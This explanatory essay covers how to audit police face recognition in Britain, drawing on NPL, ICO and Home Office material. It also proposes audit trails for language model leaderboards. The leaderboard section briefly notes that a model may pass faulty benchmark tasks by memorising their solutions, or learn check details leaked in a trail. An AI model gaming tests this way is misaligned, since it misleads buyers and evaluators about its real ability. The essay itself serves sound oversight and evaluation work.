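Oversight increased in 2026. The ICO audited several police forces and in August reported mixed compliance with data protection law, according to Local Government Lawyer's *Police forces must make sure there is clear senior oversight*. In the Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2026), published on 4 November, the government promised a specific law on police use of face recognition and an independent body with powers to enforce standards.

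### How to carry out an audit

The audited organisation can influence the result at every stage, often without breaking a rule. The British case includes examples of what to look for, though most have innocent explanations.

#### 1. Choose the auditor

An organisation that picks and pays its own auditor can choose a friendly one, narrow the questions, or control publication. The contract usually shows this, so the auditor should publish it. Readers should check who paid, who could delay or edit the findings, and whether the auditor hopes for more work from the same client.

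The Home Office commissioned NPL to test the Home Office's own system. The report still included embarrassing figures, but commissioning it probably gave the department some influence over when the public saw them. An auditor's earlier opinions matter too. Biometric Update's *UK police urged to increase use of FRT* reports that HMICFRS had encouraged forces in 2025 to use retrospective searches more, which makes its criticism in 2026 more convincing.

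#### 2. Get access

The auditor needs the installed version, its current settings and the records of past searches. The simplest way to cheat is to supply a newer or specially adjusted copy for the test. The auditor can detect this by running a few dozen pictures through both the test copy and the live system and checking that the scores are identical.

Idemia supplied the program that ran the searches in NPL's test. Suppliers often do this for convenience, and nothing suggests misuse, but a supplier's program could in principle use more computing time than the system would have in service. Missing records are a more obvious warning sign. The campaign group Big Brother Watch says police do not log their use of these searches. If so, an auditor can't establish how often a match led to the wrong person.

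#### 3. Fix the questions beforehand

The auditor should publish the groups, thresholds, error rates and pass mark before testing. Otherwise the audited organisation can press for whichever measure gives it the best result. Bot Mutiny mentions a police trial in Western Australia that scanned 1,380,882 faces and led to 122 arrests and nine incorrect alerts. That is about one incorrect alert per 153,000 faces scanned, or one for every 14 arrests. A civil liberties group disputes how the police calculated their error rate.

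NPL ran its significance tests at thresholds where it could already see differences between groups. This makes sense for an auditor looking for bias. A client who wanted a favorable result could have asked for a threshold of 0.85 instead and truthfully reported no significant difference in false positives.

Under NPL's criteria, a system counts as fair if the differences between groups are not statistically significant, which is easy to achieve with a small test. At a threshold of 2,010, Idemia's false positive rate was 9.1% for Black women and 3.2% for white women, but with only 60 and 82 volunteers in these groups, the differences among the six groups were not significant. A better criterion would set the largest acceptable difference in advance and require enough data to rule out anything larger.

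#### 4. Draw the sample

Testing on clear pictures makes a face recognition system look more accurate than it is in use. NPL describes its images as generally good, with about 200 pixels between the eyes, while HMICFRS found that officers had uploaded pictures that were blurred or showed several faces. Gallery images can also be poor. Biometric Update's *Poor quality images hold Scottish police facial recognition matches* reports that a "sizeable portion" of the images Police Scotland collected between 2019 and 2024 were unusable for face recognition. An auditor can show how realistic the test sample is by comparing its face size, angle and sharpness with those in a random selection of recent police searches.

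Real searches are imperfect test material because nobody knows for certain who is in the picture. Solved cases provide an answer, but they favour the software if its match helped to solve them. Filming volunteers with ordinary street cameras avoids both problems but costs more.

#### 5. Run the test

The auditor should record every departure from normal use. When the first results for 28 of its pictures looked wrong, NPL marked the position of the eyes by hand and reran the searches. NPL disclosed this, and the live system allows the same correction. But if a busy officer would not make the correction, the test slightly overstates the system's accuracy in practice.

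An auditor could test the operators by mixing searches with known wrong candidates into their ordinary workload and counting how many of those candidates they accept, stopping each case before anyone acts on it. Operators who know about the test will check more carefully. If they accept far fewer matches during the audit than in the weeks before it, the auditor has probably measured more careful checking than usual.

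Essex Police found possible problems with accuracy and bias in its live face recognition and stopped using it before its audit began, according to the ICO's *Why data protection lies at the heart of responsible police use* (2026). Stopping was responsible, but it meant the auditors could not watch the system at work.

#### 6. Publish the findings

An organisation that dislikes an audit's findings can delay them, release only a summary, or quote one favourable number. The police chiefs learned of NPL's findings about 15 months before publication. Computer Weekly complained that one ICO audit summary gave the priority of its recommendations but few details about them.

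The Metropolitan Police announced "just one false alert" in a trial in Croydon, south London, that scanned almost half a million people. Statewatch's *England police use of facial recognition technology growing rapidly* notes that the force had not released the full evaluation. Without it, nobody outside the force could check the count or see how many wanted people the system had missed. A contract that lets the auditor publish the full report on a fixed date prevents most selective reporting of this kind.

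#### 7. Test again after changes

An audit result applies to one software version, one threshold and one kind of gallery. The police changed their threshold twice within about a month in 2024, and each change altered the size of the bias. If the auditor has published error rates at many thresholds, as NPL did, readers who know the new threshold can look up its error rates, but a new software version needs a new test.

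Any report should name the version and settings it covers, and the organisation should publish a dated record of later changes. The Home Office has promised to monitor the new system's accuracy and fairness once it is in use. It has also said that police may change the settings nationally as a matter of policy, so such a record would be especially useful.

### Audit trails for language model leaderboards

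A similar approach could help buyers of language models, who often see a score without learning how anyone checked the test behind it. In November 2026 Ganhotra proposed a simple rule: "no leaderboard without an audit trail". The trail would accompany the score wherever a company or leaderboard published it, and would contain:

- how people reviewed the tasks, what faults they found and which tasks they removed
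- any requirements that the automatic checks assume but the task descriptions do not mention
- what the benchmark's makers did to limit and detect leaks
- how much uncertainty remains
- a second score on the cleaner tasks, if some are better than others.

Scoring only the sound tasks can change a ranking. Suppose a benchmark has 500 sound tasks and 200 faulty ones. Model A passes 420 of the sound tasks and 140 of the faulty ones, while model B passes 450 and 90. A leads overall, by 80% to 77%, but B leads on the sound tasks, by 90% to 84%. A may have passed more of the faulty tasks because it had memorised their solutions.

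OpenAI found many such faults when it reviewed SWE-bench Verified and its successor, SWE-Bench Pro. Ganhotra points out that OpenAI did not publish its verdict on each task, so nobody else can calculate the second score from its review.

He wants the same rule for companies' private benchmarks. When OpenAI released GPT-5.5, it reported 73.1% on a test called "Expert-SWE (Internal)", up from 68.5% for the previous model. It gave no scores for competitors' models and did not say how it had chosen or checked the tasks. Anthropic and the coding tool company Cursor have also advertised scores on their own tests. The companies may have good reasons to keep the tasks secret, but they could still publish the number of tasks, the review procedure and the error rate that an outside reviewer found.

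Current practice is far from this standard. Ghaderi (2026), in *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves*, scored well-known benchmark papers from 0 to 1 on how fully they described their tests. The eight papers on agents averaged 0.38, and the four on older kinds of benchmark averaged 0.66. None of the eight reported the cost of running the models. Ghaderi did the scoring alone in one pass, so the averages are uncertain. A high score also doesn't mean that the test is good.

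#### What a trail would cost

Most of the expense is expert time. For SWE-Bench Pro, five engineers reviewed each of the 286 suspicious tasks, for a total of 1,430 reviews. Assuming each review took an hour and cost $100, the total would be $143,000, though difficult tasks could take much longer. A large AI company could easily afford this, but many university groups could not. Calculating the second score costs almost nothing once the task-by-task results and verdicts exist.

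AI systems can do part of the checking. *Evaluating the evidence trace of NeurIPS 2025 contributions with agentic code auditing* (Iversen, Nasri and colleagues) used a language model to compare the claims in research papers with the underlying code, and reported 609 discrepancies in 87 papers. Researchers checked 120 of these findings and judged 1.7% incorrect, and 10% either incorrect or trivial. *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (Wang, Bianchi and colleagues, 2026) uses AI agents to search benchmark tasks for faults that human reviewers miss. The error rate among reported findings doesn't show how many faults such a system overlooks, so people should also check a random sample of the tasks in which it finds no faults.

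A detailed trail can also reveal what a task's checks require, such as a particular function name, and the next model can learn the name from it. The benchmark's makers should repair or remove such a task before publishing the details. If the makers write the trail themselves, it becomes part of an audit only when someone independent checks it.

### The limits of audits

Audits are slow. The Home Office commissioned the tests of the police software in the winter of 2023 and published them two years later. At the recent monthly rate, forces would have made about 375,000 searches in the 15 months after police chiefs learned of the bias. Language models change much faster, so a two-year audit would describe a model that few people still used. Their auditors need shorter tests they can repeat for each new version, even if these cover less.

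Auditors usually depend on the organisation they are examining for access. A regulator can demand documents, but it first has to know that they exist, and the ICO did not know about NPL's findings. Outside researchers have even less power, because a company can refuse them access or withdraw a product from public sale, as IBM did.

Suppliers can also tune their products to an audit, as they can to any test that affects sales. "Saving Face" suggested that this may already have happened with gender classification. The same 401 volunteers have now been used to test algorithms from NEC, Cognitec and Idemia. If the Home Office keeps using them and suppliers receive detailed results, later products may improve more on these volunteers than on other people. Police forces can adapt too, for example by keeping better records of officers' checks on each match without improving the checks themselves.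 New volunteers and unannounced inspections would make both kinds of gaming harder, but results from different years would be less comparable.
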